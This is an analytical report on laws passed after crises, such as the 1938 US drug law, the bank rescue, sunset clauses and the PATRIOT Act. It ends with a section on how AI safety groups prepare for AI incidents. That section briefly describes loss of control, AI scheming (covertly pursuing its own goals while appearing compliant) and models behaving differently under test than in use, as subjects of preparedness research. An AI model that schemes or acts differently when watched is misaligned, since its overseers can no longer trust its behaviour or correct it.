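The best historical case for preparation is an American law on medicines. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906. Makers of patent medicines and newspapers that depended on their advertising fought it, and Congress revised it for years without passing it.

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the product's flavour and appearance but did not test its safety, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the bottles contained none. President Roosevelt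 signed a new drug safety law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

Without the pending bill, Congress would probably have taken much longer or passed something narrower. The bill already contained definitions and enforcement powers, and its sponsors knew the subject. But the 1937 bill lacked the law's best-known provision, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators added that after the deaths, drawing on what had been learned from studying the disaster. Klein's charge applies poorly to this law, because its opponents had had years to make their case in public and the poisonings did not stop them from continuing.

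### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) is a case of preparation without a crisis. HFCs, which are used in refrigerators and air conditioners, replaced chemicals that had damaged the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, agreed to phase them down.

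Chatham House, a British think tank that recommends a similar approach for AI, cites the agreement as a success for "off-the-shelf" drafting. It says a full American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and that having the draft made agreement faster. The dates support the first claim, since small island states proposed an HFC amendment in 2009 and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon put forward their own. The claim about speed is harder to accept, because seven years then passed before governments agreed. Chatham House also wrongly describes the result as an agreement on protecting the ozone layer. HFCs do little harm to ozone, and the purpose was to limit warming.

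A disaster didn't make the agreement possible either. Chatham House credits "political alignment", and the parties spent much of the intervening time bargaining over which countries would cut first. The final text gave developing countries later dates than rich ones, and gave India and several Gulf states even later dates. Because a draft had been available for seven years, every government had something definite to object to. This benefit of preparing early comes from the long argument, not from acting quickly in an emergency.

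### Cyber incident reporting

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an advocate who writes on Substack as gabsherm wants people worried about AI to prepare for the next crisis, and offers the Cyberspace Solarium Commission as a model. Congress created the commission to develop a national strategy against cyber attacks. It published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020, nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into federal agencies through an update to widely used software. Gabsherm says that the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 drew heavily on those recommendations, and that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of them within five years.

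The link to the 2022 law is sound, since one of the recommendations called for a national incident reporting law. CSC 2.0, the private project that continued the commission's work, gave the 80 percent figure in 2024, but it counted recommendations that were nearing implementation along with those the government had fully carried out. The share that was finished was considerably lower, and CSC 2.0 had an interest in a good result.

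The figure is also weak evidence about crises. The commission's greatest success in Congress was the annual defence act for 2021, which contained about 25 of its recommendations, including a national cyber director in the White House. Both houses had passed that act by 11 December 2020, two days before the SolarWinds hack became public. Four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress, which probably helped more than any emergency did. This matters for advocates outside government, and gabsherm concedes that in all the post's examples the legislation came out of relationships inside government.

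The reporting law itself took 15 months after SolarWinds. The government had learned of the hack because a security company, FireEye, found the intruders in its own network and chose to disclose it. A duty to report therefore addressed a real gap, though it would not have kept the hackers out. Sponsors disagreed about whether companies should have 24 or 72 hours to report, and supporters failed to get the measure into the defence act of December 2021. It passed in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Congress left the details to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which published its proposed rule in April 2024. The affected companies had ample opportunity to object during this process, and did.

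### The bank rescue of 2008

The advocate's other main example is the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the $700 billion rescue that Congress passed after Lehman Brothers collapsed. According to gabsherm, its terms came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This account merges two documents. In April 2008 two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a longer memo, known as "break the glass", about what the government might do if the banking system began to fail. The three-page text was a draft bill that set the terms of the negotiation. The thinking behind it was months old, but the Treasury improvised the text in the days after Lehman's collapse and sent it to Congress on 20 September.

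It was also a poor text. It would have let the Treasury secretary buy $700 billion of mortgage-related assets and barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a much longer version on 29 September, share prices plunged, and Congress passed an amended one on 3 October. Legislators had added oversight bodies and limits on executives' pay. But the final law also let the secretary buy any other financial instrument he judged necessary for market stability, provided he consulted the chairman of the Federal Reserve and notified Congress.

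The Treasury relied on that clause. On 14 October it announced that it would spend up to $250 billion on bank shares, and in November it dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets. In December it used the fund to lend to the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler. Buying shares may well have been the better policy, and the April memo had listed it as an alternative. But Congress had debated a plan to buy bad mortgages, and most constituents would have been surprised to learn that Congress had also approved a loan to Chrysler.

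The four cases differ a great deal in how long people had to react.

| Measure | Earliest version | Event | Adopted | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | June 1933 | Poisonings, autumn 1937 | June 1938 | about 8 months |
| Kigali Amendment | 2009 | None | October 2016 | – |
| Cyber incident reporting | March 2020 | SolarWinds, December 2020 | March 2022 | 15 months |
| Bank rescue | April 2008 | Lehman, September 2008 | October 2008 | 18 days |

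In eight months, Congress was able to write a provision about the kind of product that had killed people, but in 18 days it could do little more than add supervision to a power whose use it could not foresee. This suggests that preparation works best when legislators still have time to change the text. Four cases can't prove it, especially since advocates chose some of them because the measure passed. Nobody keeps a list of the careful drafts that never got a chance to pass, or of the improvised laws that turned out well.

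### Romano's objection

Romano objects that laws passed in financial crises typically recycle proposals designed for quite unrelated problems, because Congress needs something it can enact quickly. A remedy chosen before anyone understands why the crisis happened will suit it only by luck.

Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. The act required independent audit committees, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies certify their internal controls, the checks they run on their own bookkeeping. Campaigners had been promoting such rules for some time, although published research gave little reason to think they would prevent bad audits. Congress took the provision on internal controls from a 1991 law about banks and applied it to public companies of every size. By her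 account, nobody analysed whether the provision suited them, and Congress didn't exempt the smallest companies until it passed another act eight years later.

Romano makes a similar argument about the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in a postscript, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. Her examples of ready-made proposals are the Volcker rule, which bars banks from trading on their own account, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had published the idea for such a bureau in 2007. Romano also points out that the 848-page act did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that she considers central to the crisis. When a law deals at length with its sponsors' older concerns but leaves out a main cause of the disaster, the prepared text has probably displaced a better one.

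The objection depends on how soon the cause becomes clear. Chemists identified the poison in the elixir within days, so by 1938 Congress knew what had gone wrong. Economists were still arguing about what caused the 2008 crash years after Dodd-Frank passed. A prepared measure is much riskier when the cause is still disputed, because nobody can yet tell whether the measure addresses it.

Some of Romano's evidence also suggests that calm drafting is not enough. The Basel accords are international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Central bankers and regulators began work on the second accord in 1998 and approved it in 2004, with plenty of expertise, little press attention and no crisis in their own banks to hurry them. Romano nevertheless blames the accords for encouraging banks worldwide to hold the same mortgage assets, so that a fall in their value became a global crisis. She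 attributes this partly to political bargaining and partly to regulators' inability to predict how firms will change their behaviour in response to a rule. If she is right, more time beforehand would not have produced a good rule, and anyone who prepares a measure in advance should expect to have got something wrong.

Romano proposes a sunset clause that takes effect after five or six years, when people should know more about the crisis and the law. Independent experts would review the law against criteria written into it, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation. Romano and Levin made the case again in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021), arguing that crisis laws are hard to change while financial markets keep innovating.

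### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks this remedy would undo the only laws that protect ordinary investors. He summarised his argument in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. Suppose a rule would save ten million small investors $20 each and cost ten banks $15 million each. The investors would gain $200 million and the banks would lose $150 million, so the rule is worth having. But no investor will spend a week in Washington for $20, while every bank will pay a lobbyist to save $15 million, so in normal times the banks win.

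A crisis changes this by making it worthwhile for a politician or campaigner, whom Coffee calls a political entrepreneur, to bear the cost of organising the investors. The investors' victory is temporary, because once the crisis has passed, the industry regains its influence, regulators hesitate to apply the new law, enforcement weakens and legislators cut parts of it back. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee (2018) later wrote that the Dodd-Frank Act was imperfect but contained important reforms, and that it had met resistance from the start. He thinks that rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others, are especially vulnerable. Even unions and pension funds may side with the banks against these rules, because tighter rules can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

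Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes, but says that the later half of the cycle usually removes them quickly. An expiry date would mainly help the industry, because opponents can block a bill at many points in Congress, as Romano herself shows by listing them. Those obstacles normally make a crisis law hard to repeal, but if the law has a sunset clause, opponents can use them to prevent its renewal. Her guaranteed vote makes it harder to block a renewal in committee, but both houses and the president would still have to agree to it.

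Romano answers that the investors' side is well organised. Unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby all year round, and unions made up nine of the fifteen largest American campaign donors between 1989 and 2014. Businesses also often disagree with one another. She says that one industry would find it harder to control a public review with hearings than the quiet work of an agency. This fairly corrects the picture of helpless investors, but it doesn't address Coffee's point about systemic risk, because a union with plenty of money may still prefer more lending to safer banks.

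She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself, since he says both that industry pressure guts good rules after a crisis and that bad ones get corrected in the same period. Both can be true, because an industry will press to remove whatever costs it money, and some of that will be badly drafted. But Coffee can't claim that this process separates the mistakes from the protections, and the eight years that small companies waited for relief from Sarbanes-Oxley suggest that it isn't always quick.

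### How much depends on the crisis

Romano and Coffee agree that major financial laws follow crises, and other scholars have tested this. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, took 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three financial crises or within two years of the end of one, and found ten. To compare crisis years with others she used a logit model, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event:

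P(Congress passes an important banking law in a given year) = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × crisis

Here "crisis" is 1 in a crisis year and 0 otherwise. Romano estimated b₁ at 1.35, and since e^1.35 is about 3.9, the odds of an important law were nearly four times as high in a crisis year. Important laws passed in 10 of the 21 crisis years and 12 of the other 63 years. The crisis laws also contained more regulation and were more complex. Romano acknowledges that none of this shows they were bad policy.

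Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, measured the importance of laws with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank pages. The pattern of important laws following crises fitted laws on securities, such as shares and bonds, very well, but fitted banking laws far less well. Important banking laws passed in twelve ordinary years, which counts against the view that only a crisis can move Congress. Ohlrogge concluded that banking reformers would be unwise to wait for the next crash. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes that either opportunistic activists or entrenched interests write financial laws.

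This evidence weakens Coffee's argument less than it seems to. He claims that dispersed investors need a crisis to win, and a law passed in a quiet year may be one that the industry wanted. But Romano's 2024 paper gives a reason to doubt that the industry would always use an expiry date to end a law. Large banks that have already paid to comply may prefer to keep rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and she quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the business. A renewal debate might therefore keep the law in place and change it to favour the biggest firms even more.

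Romano makes a good case for checking whether a ready-made text fits the crisis and for reviewing it later. She has not shown that crisis laws do more harm than good, or that making them lapse automatically is the safest way to get them reviewed. Coffee gives a good reason not to treat the quiet years as neutral, because waiting for calm can let whoever is best organised decide. But his argument doesn't establish whether a particular crisis law serves the dispersed public or only the entrepreneur who claims to speak for it.

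Friedman, from the other side of politics, reasoned the same way in his story about the post office, where the people who would lose from reform were organised and those who would gain were not. A supporter of charter schools in New Orleans could draw the same contrast between the teachers' union and the city's parents. Coffee's theory would then justify using the storm, but only if the parents were the ones who wanted the change, and nobody could ask them in the autumn of 2005.

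## Five tests for a measure passed after a crisis

The drug law of 1938 and the takeover of the New Orleans schools both followed a disaster and drew on earlier work. They differ in how closely the measure matched the disaster, how long opponents had known the text, and whether they could still object. These differences suggest five tests for any measure whose supporters cite a crisis: fit, prior publicity, scrutiny, reversibility and interest. The list is this report's own synthesis. Besides the cases already described, it draws mainly on a British parliamentary committee's questions about hurried bills and an American proposal for limiting emergency powers.

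Researchers usually define a crisis law by when it passed, as Romano did with banking laws. The legal scholar Vermeule counts an antiterrorism statute as emergency lawmaking if it passes within one year of a major attack. But when judging a single measure, the sponsors' argument matters more than the date, so a law passed three years after a crisis still needs testing if its sponsors cite the crisis to justify it.

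### The House of Lords questions

In 2009 the Constitution Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the British Parliament, studied fast-track bills. These are bills that the government says Parliament must pass quickly, and then pushes through by using its control of the timetable. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) counted more than 30 in about 20 years, on subjects from terrorism to dangerous dogs. No witness could list all the circumstances that justify such speed, and the committee agreed that it was impossible. It recommended instead that the minister in charge answer eight questions:

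1. Why is fast-tracking necessary?
2. What justifies it for each element of the bill?
3. What has the government done to give Parliament as much time as possible?
4. How far could interested parties and outside groups influence the policy?
5. Does the bill have a sunset clause, and if not, why not?
6. Are there arrangements to review the law afterwards, and if not, why not?
7. Has anyone checked whether existing law is sufficient?
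8. Have the relevant parliamentary committees had a chance to examine the bill?

The committee said it would advise the Lords to refuse a fast timetable if the answers were inadequate, but Eric Metcalfe of the human rights group JUSTICE told the inquiry that he knew of no such refusal in the previous 20 or 30 years. According to the House of Lords Library's *Fast-tracking legislation*, the government replied that ministers were prepared to justify their haste on these points, but that it would consider sunset clauses case by case. The committee has since gone further. Its *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025), a compilation of its recent positions, includes the rule that the government should not fast-track changes it intends to be permanent.

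The eight questions cover scrutiny and later review well, and two address fit. None addresses who would benefit or whether anyone had seen the text before the emergency.

### Fit

One test is whether the measure would have prevented the event or made it less harmful, had it been in force. To apply it, a reader has to compare the measure, clause by clause, with an account of how the event happened, preferably from investigators who don't work for the measure's sponsors. If there is no such account yet, nobody knows whether the measure would have helped, which was Romano's complaint about financial laws.

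The comparison has to go clause by clause because fast-moving bills attract additions. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that officials with one or two things in "the back pocket" can hardly resist adding them to an emergency bill. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, suspected that the Home Office kept clauses ready for such occasions, though its witness admitted he couldn't prove it. The committee's question about each element of the bill is aimed at this practice. Its question about existing law also helps, because if the conduct that caused the disaster was already illegal, the problem was probably enforcement, and a second prohibition would have changed little.

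An advocate can pass this test by describing the event loosely. If the child's injury outside the school is described as "a failure of road safety", the old plan for parking charges fits. To prevent this, we can ask which step in the chain of events the measure would have interrupted. But a measure should be able to pass even if it covers more than the exact cause of the last disaster. The 1938 law covered every new drug, not only those dissolved in diethylene glycol, and it fitted well because the poison had reached patients through the lack of a safety check.

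### Prior publicity

The next test is whether opponents could read and criticize the text before the event. A dated bill, a hearing record or a published critique will show that they could, and the best evidence is a change the sponsors made in response to criticism. Clive Walker, a specialist in terrorism law, urged the Lords committee to demand drafts of antiterrorism laws from the government long before an attack made proper scrutiny impossible.

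An organisation can easily publish a proposal without exposing it to criticism, either by posting the draft where nobody will read it or by publishing the principle and withholding the clause that gives a minister the power. Even a famous proposal may not have reached the people it would affect. Friedman's voucher plan had been in print for decades, but a New Orleans parent had no particular reason to study it before Hurricane Katrina. A sceptic should ask who responded to the draft and whether the legislature is considering the same text.

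Publicity can also count against a measure if legislators examined it in calm conditions and rejected it. Its sponsors should then be able to say what the crisis revealed that the legislators didn't know. Sometimes they have a good answer, and people change their minds for good reasons. If only the opponents' ability to resist has changed, Klein's charge applies.

The test is of little use for a measure written after the event, because there was nothing to publish beforehand. Scrutiny of such a measure has to come afterwards.

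### Scrutiny

Time is the easiest part of scrutiny to measure. In the House of Lords, the recommended minimum intervals are two weekends between a bill's introduction and its first debate, then 14 days before the committee stage. For a long or complex bill, there are another 14 days before the next stage, and for all bills there are three sitting days before the last stage. The total for a long or complex bill is well over a month in one chamber. The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it had cleared both chambers by 25 March. The Scottish Parliament passed its own coronavirus bill in a single day.

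Even a long debate achieves little if nobody can change the text. Sir Joseph Pilling, another retired civil servant, told the Lords committee about the 1972 law that imposed direct rule on Northern Ireland. The government had put nearly identical bills through both chambers at once, so it could not accept any amendment without missing its deadline. Pilling had to write notes for the minister explaining why each amendment was terrible. He could not include the only real argument against them, which was that the minister needed his powers by Maundy Thursday.

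The relevant evidence is who testified, whether opponents had time to read the final text, and whether anyone succeeded in changing it. People affected by the measure must also be able to take part, which most residents of New Orleans could not do. An advocate can make the process look open to a casual observer by inviting friendly witnesses, or by holding hearings on one text and a vote on another. JUSTICE warned the Lords committee that although campaign groups often manage to produce a briefing on an emergency bill, this doesn't show that the public had an adequate chance to take part.

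It is harder to show that haste produces worse law. The Law Society told the committee that rushed legislation was always bad, but its witness could name only one fast-tracked act that had turned out unworkable or redundant, the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991. Another witness, the law professor John McEldowney, conceded that the effect of scrutiny on quality was difficult to prove. Scrutiny is easier to defend as a requirement of a legitimate process than as a way to improve the law.

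### Reversibility

A reader should find out whether the measure expires, who decides on renewal, and what those people will know when they decide. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, accepted that governments need extraordinary powers after a terrorist attack, partly to reassure a frightened public. But he worried that politicians would turn a short panic into permanent restrictions. He therefore proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", in which the government needs more votes each time it wants to extend those powers.

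| Stage | Approval needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the attack | President or prime minister alone | One week, or two at most if the legislature is not sitting |
| First vote | Simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60% | Two months |
| Third vote | 70% | Two months |
| Every later vote | 80% | Two months |

The 80 percent requirement would apply from about six or seven months after the first vote. Ackerman thought few legislatures could sustain that level of support unless terrorists kept striking. He also expected the prospect of later votes to restrain a president from the start, since a president who abused the powers would lose support needed for those votes. The minority party could stop the government from campaigning as the country's only saviour. Nervous legislators could prove they were tough on terrorism by voting for the emergency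 at first, then oppose it later at less risk to themselves.

Ackerman's escalator suits the kind of power he designed it for, one that the state uses against individuals, such as detaining people without the usual evidence. It would work badly for most other laws. If the drug law of 1938 had needed 80 percent support every two months, the makers of patent medicines could have ended it by persuading just over a fifth of either chamber. Coffee's objection to sunset clauses therefore applies much more strongly to the escalator. When a rule protects a scattered public from an organised industry, a scheduled review is safer than a minority veto.

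Renewing a law under an ordinary sunset clause takes only an ordinary vote, and these clauses have a poor record. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) examined their use in terrorism and COVID-19 laws and found that legislatures usually renewed the powers or made them permanent. It cites an international study by the political scientist John Finn, who concluded in 2010 that it is extremely rare for antiterrorism laws to expire. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, passed after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, lasted in successive versions for more than 25 years.

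Reviews often disappoint too. In a foreword to the study, Lord Norton, who had sat on the Lords committee in 2009, writes that renewal debates may be short and poorly attended, and that the promise of a later review can lead legislators to take too much on trust when they pass the law. *Transplantation*, a book chapter on counter-terrorism law, gives one reason renewal is so common. Legislators who want a power to lapse have to show that the threat has gone, and few politicians want to answer for that judgement if another attack follows.

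Some sunset clauses that allow renewal have eventually ended the powers they covered, though. Molloy and colleagues quote two, a Canadian clause from 2001 and a British one from 2006. Canada's House of Commons voted in 2007 against extending preventive arrest and compulsory investigative hearings, although Parliament restored them in 2013. In January 2011 the British government let the 28-day limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge fall back to 14 days. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues from another American case, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, that expiry dates produce a real public debate in which the executive has to take part. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Reports that people at the FBI had misused it led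 to calls to revoke it altogether, but Congress renewed it in 2024.

Most of this research consists of case studies of security laws, and it can't show how often similar powers would have ended without an expiry date. It does show that a sunset clause guarantees little beyond a vote. Molloy and colleagues recommend that the law also require a review by an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to control the committees that oversee an emergency, because a government will be tempted to hide its mistakes when it needs more votes.

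A sponsor who wants a permanent law can get around all this in several ways. The sponsor can put expiry dates only on the clauses they are willing to lose. They can also offer an expiry date to win over doubters, which Molloy and colleagues call a "spoonful of sugar", and then campaign to remove it. Some effects also outlast the law. When the New Orleans schools returned to local control in 2018, the teachers dismissed after the storm did not get their old jobs back.

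### Interest

Anyone who promotes a measure may gain money, power or protection from blame, so the useful questions are who gains, how much, and whether they said so when they asked for the measure. Lobbying registers, donor lists, contracts and shareholdings provide part of the answer, as does knowing who drafted the measure.

Public bodies have interests too. Ackerman says that a terrorist attack deeply embarrasses the military, the police and the intelligence services, because whatever they did was not enough. He expects them to shift responsibility for past mistakes and strike out aggressively. New powers help with both, since asking for them implies that the old powers were inadequate.

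Gaining from a measure doesn't prove bad faith, since Coffee's political entrepreneurs expect a reward too. The test is mostly about disclosure. An advocate can meet it superficially by revealing a small interest and keeping quiet about a larger one, or by funding a group that appears independent. A company may also say that a rule would cost it money without mentioning that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. One check is whether the promoters would still benefit if the measure failed to prevent another disaster. If they would, their confidence in it is weak evidence that it works.

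### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. Its ten titles covered subjects including wiretaps, money laundering and border control, so the tests give different results for different parts of it.

The provisions on sharing information fit the crisis best. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that agencies had not told each other what they knew. The CIA learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not start looking for them until late August 2001. The act made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to exchange such information, although the commission also found that officials had misunderstood the old rules and applied them too strictly. Section 213 fits much less well,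 because it lets investigators in any kind of federal criminal case search a home and tell the occupant afterwards. Federal courts reported about 11,000 requests under this power in the 2013 fiscal year, of which most concerned drugs and about 50 concerned terrorism.

Officials had wanted several of these powers before the attacks. A 1999 bill against methamphetamine contained a provision on secret searches much like section 213. Congress dropped it, and the attacks revealed little about such searches that Congress had not known then. In 2000 the Clinton administration proposed extending to the internet the orders that let police record which numbers a suspect calls, and a version of this became section 216. Much of the title on money laundering came from bills introduced in Congress in 2000 and 2001. Opponents had therefore already seen much of the act and defeated some of it.

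The scrutiny was worse than 45 days might suggest. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft about a week after the attacks. The House Judiciary Committee questioned the attorney general, rewrote the draft, and approved its own version by 36 votes to none. The full House never voted on that version, because on 12 October House leaders replaced it with a text close to the Senate's, which the House passed the same day. The Senate had passed its bill the night before without a committee vote. Leaders of both chambers then settled the final text with the administration in private, while many congressional offices were closed because of anthrax letters. They introduced it as a new bill on 23 October, the House passed it the next day, and the Senate passed it on 25 October.

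On reversibility, section 224 set an expiry date of 31 December 2005 for 16 provisions on surveillance. It exempted others, including sections 213 and 216, so two of the powers that officials had sought before the attacks were permanent from the start. Within 18 months, Republicans led by Senator Orrin Hatch were trying to repeal the expiry date (Walker 2003, *Sunrise, Sunset*), but they did not succeed.

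Molloy and colleagues say that Congress renewed the act several times after only very limited evaluation, which is fair for the 2010 and 2011 extensions but too harsh on the first renewal. The House Judiciary Committee held about a dozen hearings in 2005, and in December a group of senators from both parties blocked the bill until they won some concessions. Even so, the law that Bush signed in March 2006 made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It set new expiry dates for the other two: section 206, on wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another, and section 215, which let the FBI demand business records and other "tangible things". Congress extended both in 2010 and 2011.

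Ackerman's percentages show how much depends on the voting rule.

| Vote | House of Representatives | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, October 2001 | 357–66 (84%) | 98–1 (99%) |
| First long renewal, 2005–06 | 251–174 (59%) | 89–10 (90%) |
| Four-year extension, May 2011 | 250–153 (62%) | 72–23 (76%) |

In October 2001 the act would have cleared even the 80 percent threshold, so requiring that much support at the start would have changed nothing. Four years later, its renewal would have failed in the House at 60 percent. The escalator would have ended the powers or forced their supporters to bargain for much wider agreement. Whether that would have been good depends on the provision, because the package also included useful rules on sharing information.

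Section 215 shows that a review needs evidence of how a power is used and whether it works, as well as a date. In June 2013 newspapers revealed, from documents leaked by the former National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency was using the section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which a secret court had approved in 2006. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day a new law, the USA FREEDOM Act, restored it without bulk collection. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension, and sections 206 and 215 expired, although investigators could still use them in cases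 that had begun earlier.

The expiry date forced a vote in 2015, but the debate that year also depended on a leak that had revealed how the agency was using Section 215. The section had come up for renewal in 2010 and 2011 without comparable debate, because most people did not know how it was being used. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, was therefore only partly right to credit the expiry date with opening the debate.

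The same secrecy matters for the interest test because the public could judge what the Justice Department and the FBI wanted from the act, but not how they used the powers it gave them. Both agencies openly wanted the act and stood to gain from it. But they got their new powers before anyone had properly investigated the old failures. Congress began its joint inquiry in February 2002, and the independent commission did not exist until that November.

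### Weighing a mixed result

Most measures will do well on some tests and badly on others, and counting the passes would be misleading because the tests don't all matter equally. Fit matters most, because a crisis can't justify a clause that would not have helped, however openly its sponsors promoted it. The clause may still be a good idea, and they can reintroduce it on the normal timetable. By this standard, the information-sharing provisions of the PATRIOT Act had a claim to quick passage in 2001, but section 213 did not.

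Prior publicity and scrutiny can partly replace each other, since both give opponents a chance to find faults. A bill debated for four years needs less time after a disaster than one nobody has seen, if its text hasn't changed. Reversibility can make up for weak scrutiny only if people can undo the measure's effects and reviewers will know how officials have used the power. An undisclosed interest makes the other tests less reliable, because the people who hold it probably supplied much of the evidence on fit. When the interest is large but open, it is sensible to demand better evidence from someone else.

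The tests can't predict results. The New Orleans school takeover would do badly on scrutiny, although the students benefited, and someone who cares mainly about output legitimacy may object to the tests for that reason. But even if a measure that fails the tests turns out well, its sponsors have taken a risk with other people's lives without asking them.

### When urgency is an excuse

Urgency can excuse a short debate, but it is a poor excuse for failing the other tests. A measure that would not have helped isn't urgent, and disclosing an interest or adding an expiry date takes very little time.

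A minister who claims urgency should be able to say what harm each week of delay would do. The government's later conduct can also help show whether the urgency was real. The Lords committee found six bills that had gone through the House of Commons in one day and then followed the normal timetable in the Lords, which led some to doubt the emergency. The slower pace can have an innocent explanation, such as the approaching summer recess in the case of the Dangerous Dogs Act. There are usually options between a normal timetable and none. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told the committee that even where there was a case for speed, governments often went faster than they needed to.

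Public anger is the hardest claim to judge, but it justifies a prompt announcement more readily than a prompt statute. People lose confidence in a government that appears helpless. Chilcot recalled that Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the 1974 terrorism law, said the best headline of his career was "Jenkins acts". When the government rushed out a bill in 2009 to deal with the scandal over members' expenses, the Lords committee called it the product of a desire "simply to see something done". The committee doubted that a "cobbled together bill" would restore public trust, according to UK Parliament's *Committee criticise fast tracking of Parliamentary Standards Bill* (2009).

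The committee did accept the haste of the Coronavirus Act, which contained a sunset clause. The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act of 2025 is a harder case. According to The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad*, the government recalled Parliament on a Saturday for the first time since the Falklands War, and said that it was protecting more than 2,700 jobs at the Scunthorpe steelworks. The blast furnaces there were running short of raw materials and would have been very difficult to restart once cold. This was a good reason to pass the bill in a day. But the act has no expiry date, and Baroness Laing, a member of the Constitution Committee, complained during the debate that the government had not answered all the committee's questions. Ministers promised to report to Parliament on how they used the powers, but accepted no legal duty to do so.

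If legislators skip the usual scrutiny of a measure because it is urgent, they should scrutinize it later. The Lords committee recommended a review of every fast-tracked law, ideally within one year and at most within two. By then investigators may have established what caused the crisis, and opponents will have had time to read the law.

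## What AI safety groups have prepared for an AI incident

In the years before July 2026, AI safety groups (non-profits, institutes and campaigns that work to reduce severe risks from AI) wrote plans for when an AI system does serious harm. Broader research institutes, such as RAND in the United States and Chatham House in Britain, did the same. Some of this work covers how to handle the incident, including how officials find out, whom a company must tell, who can shut the system down and what the public should hear. The rest covers what to pass afterwards and how, and includes draft bills, treaties ready to sign and strategies for getting them adopted.

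Klein's charge applies mainly to measures people want to pass after a crisis. It applies less to emergency preparations such as a town's flood drills, which don't depend on a flood changing anyone's mind. When a legislature has ignored a bill for two years, its advocates do need something to change minds, and after a crisis the bill may pass because people are confused, absent or misled by exaggeration rather than because they consent to it.

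### Detecting, reporting and containing an incident

Several of these plans borrow from fields in which governments already prepare for threats they can't predict. Wasil and colleagues' *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to suggest what the American federal government should do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Developers did most of the monitoring themselves, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

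The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since listed seven signs to look for, including scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to do what its developers want.

The proposals on reporting are more concrete, and legislators have already adopted some. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes three phases. A company would have to make a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, notify a government agency of any incident, and then let the agency help revise its safety procedures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines in existing rules.

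| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

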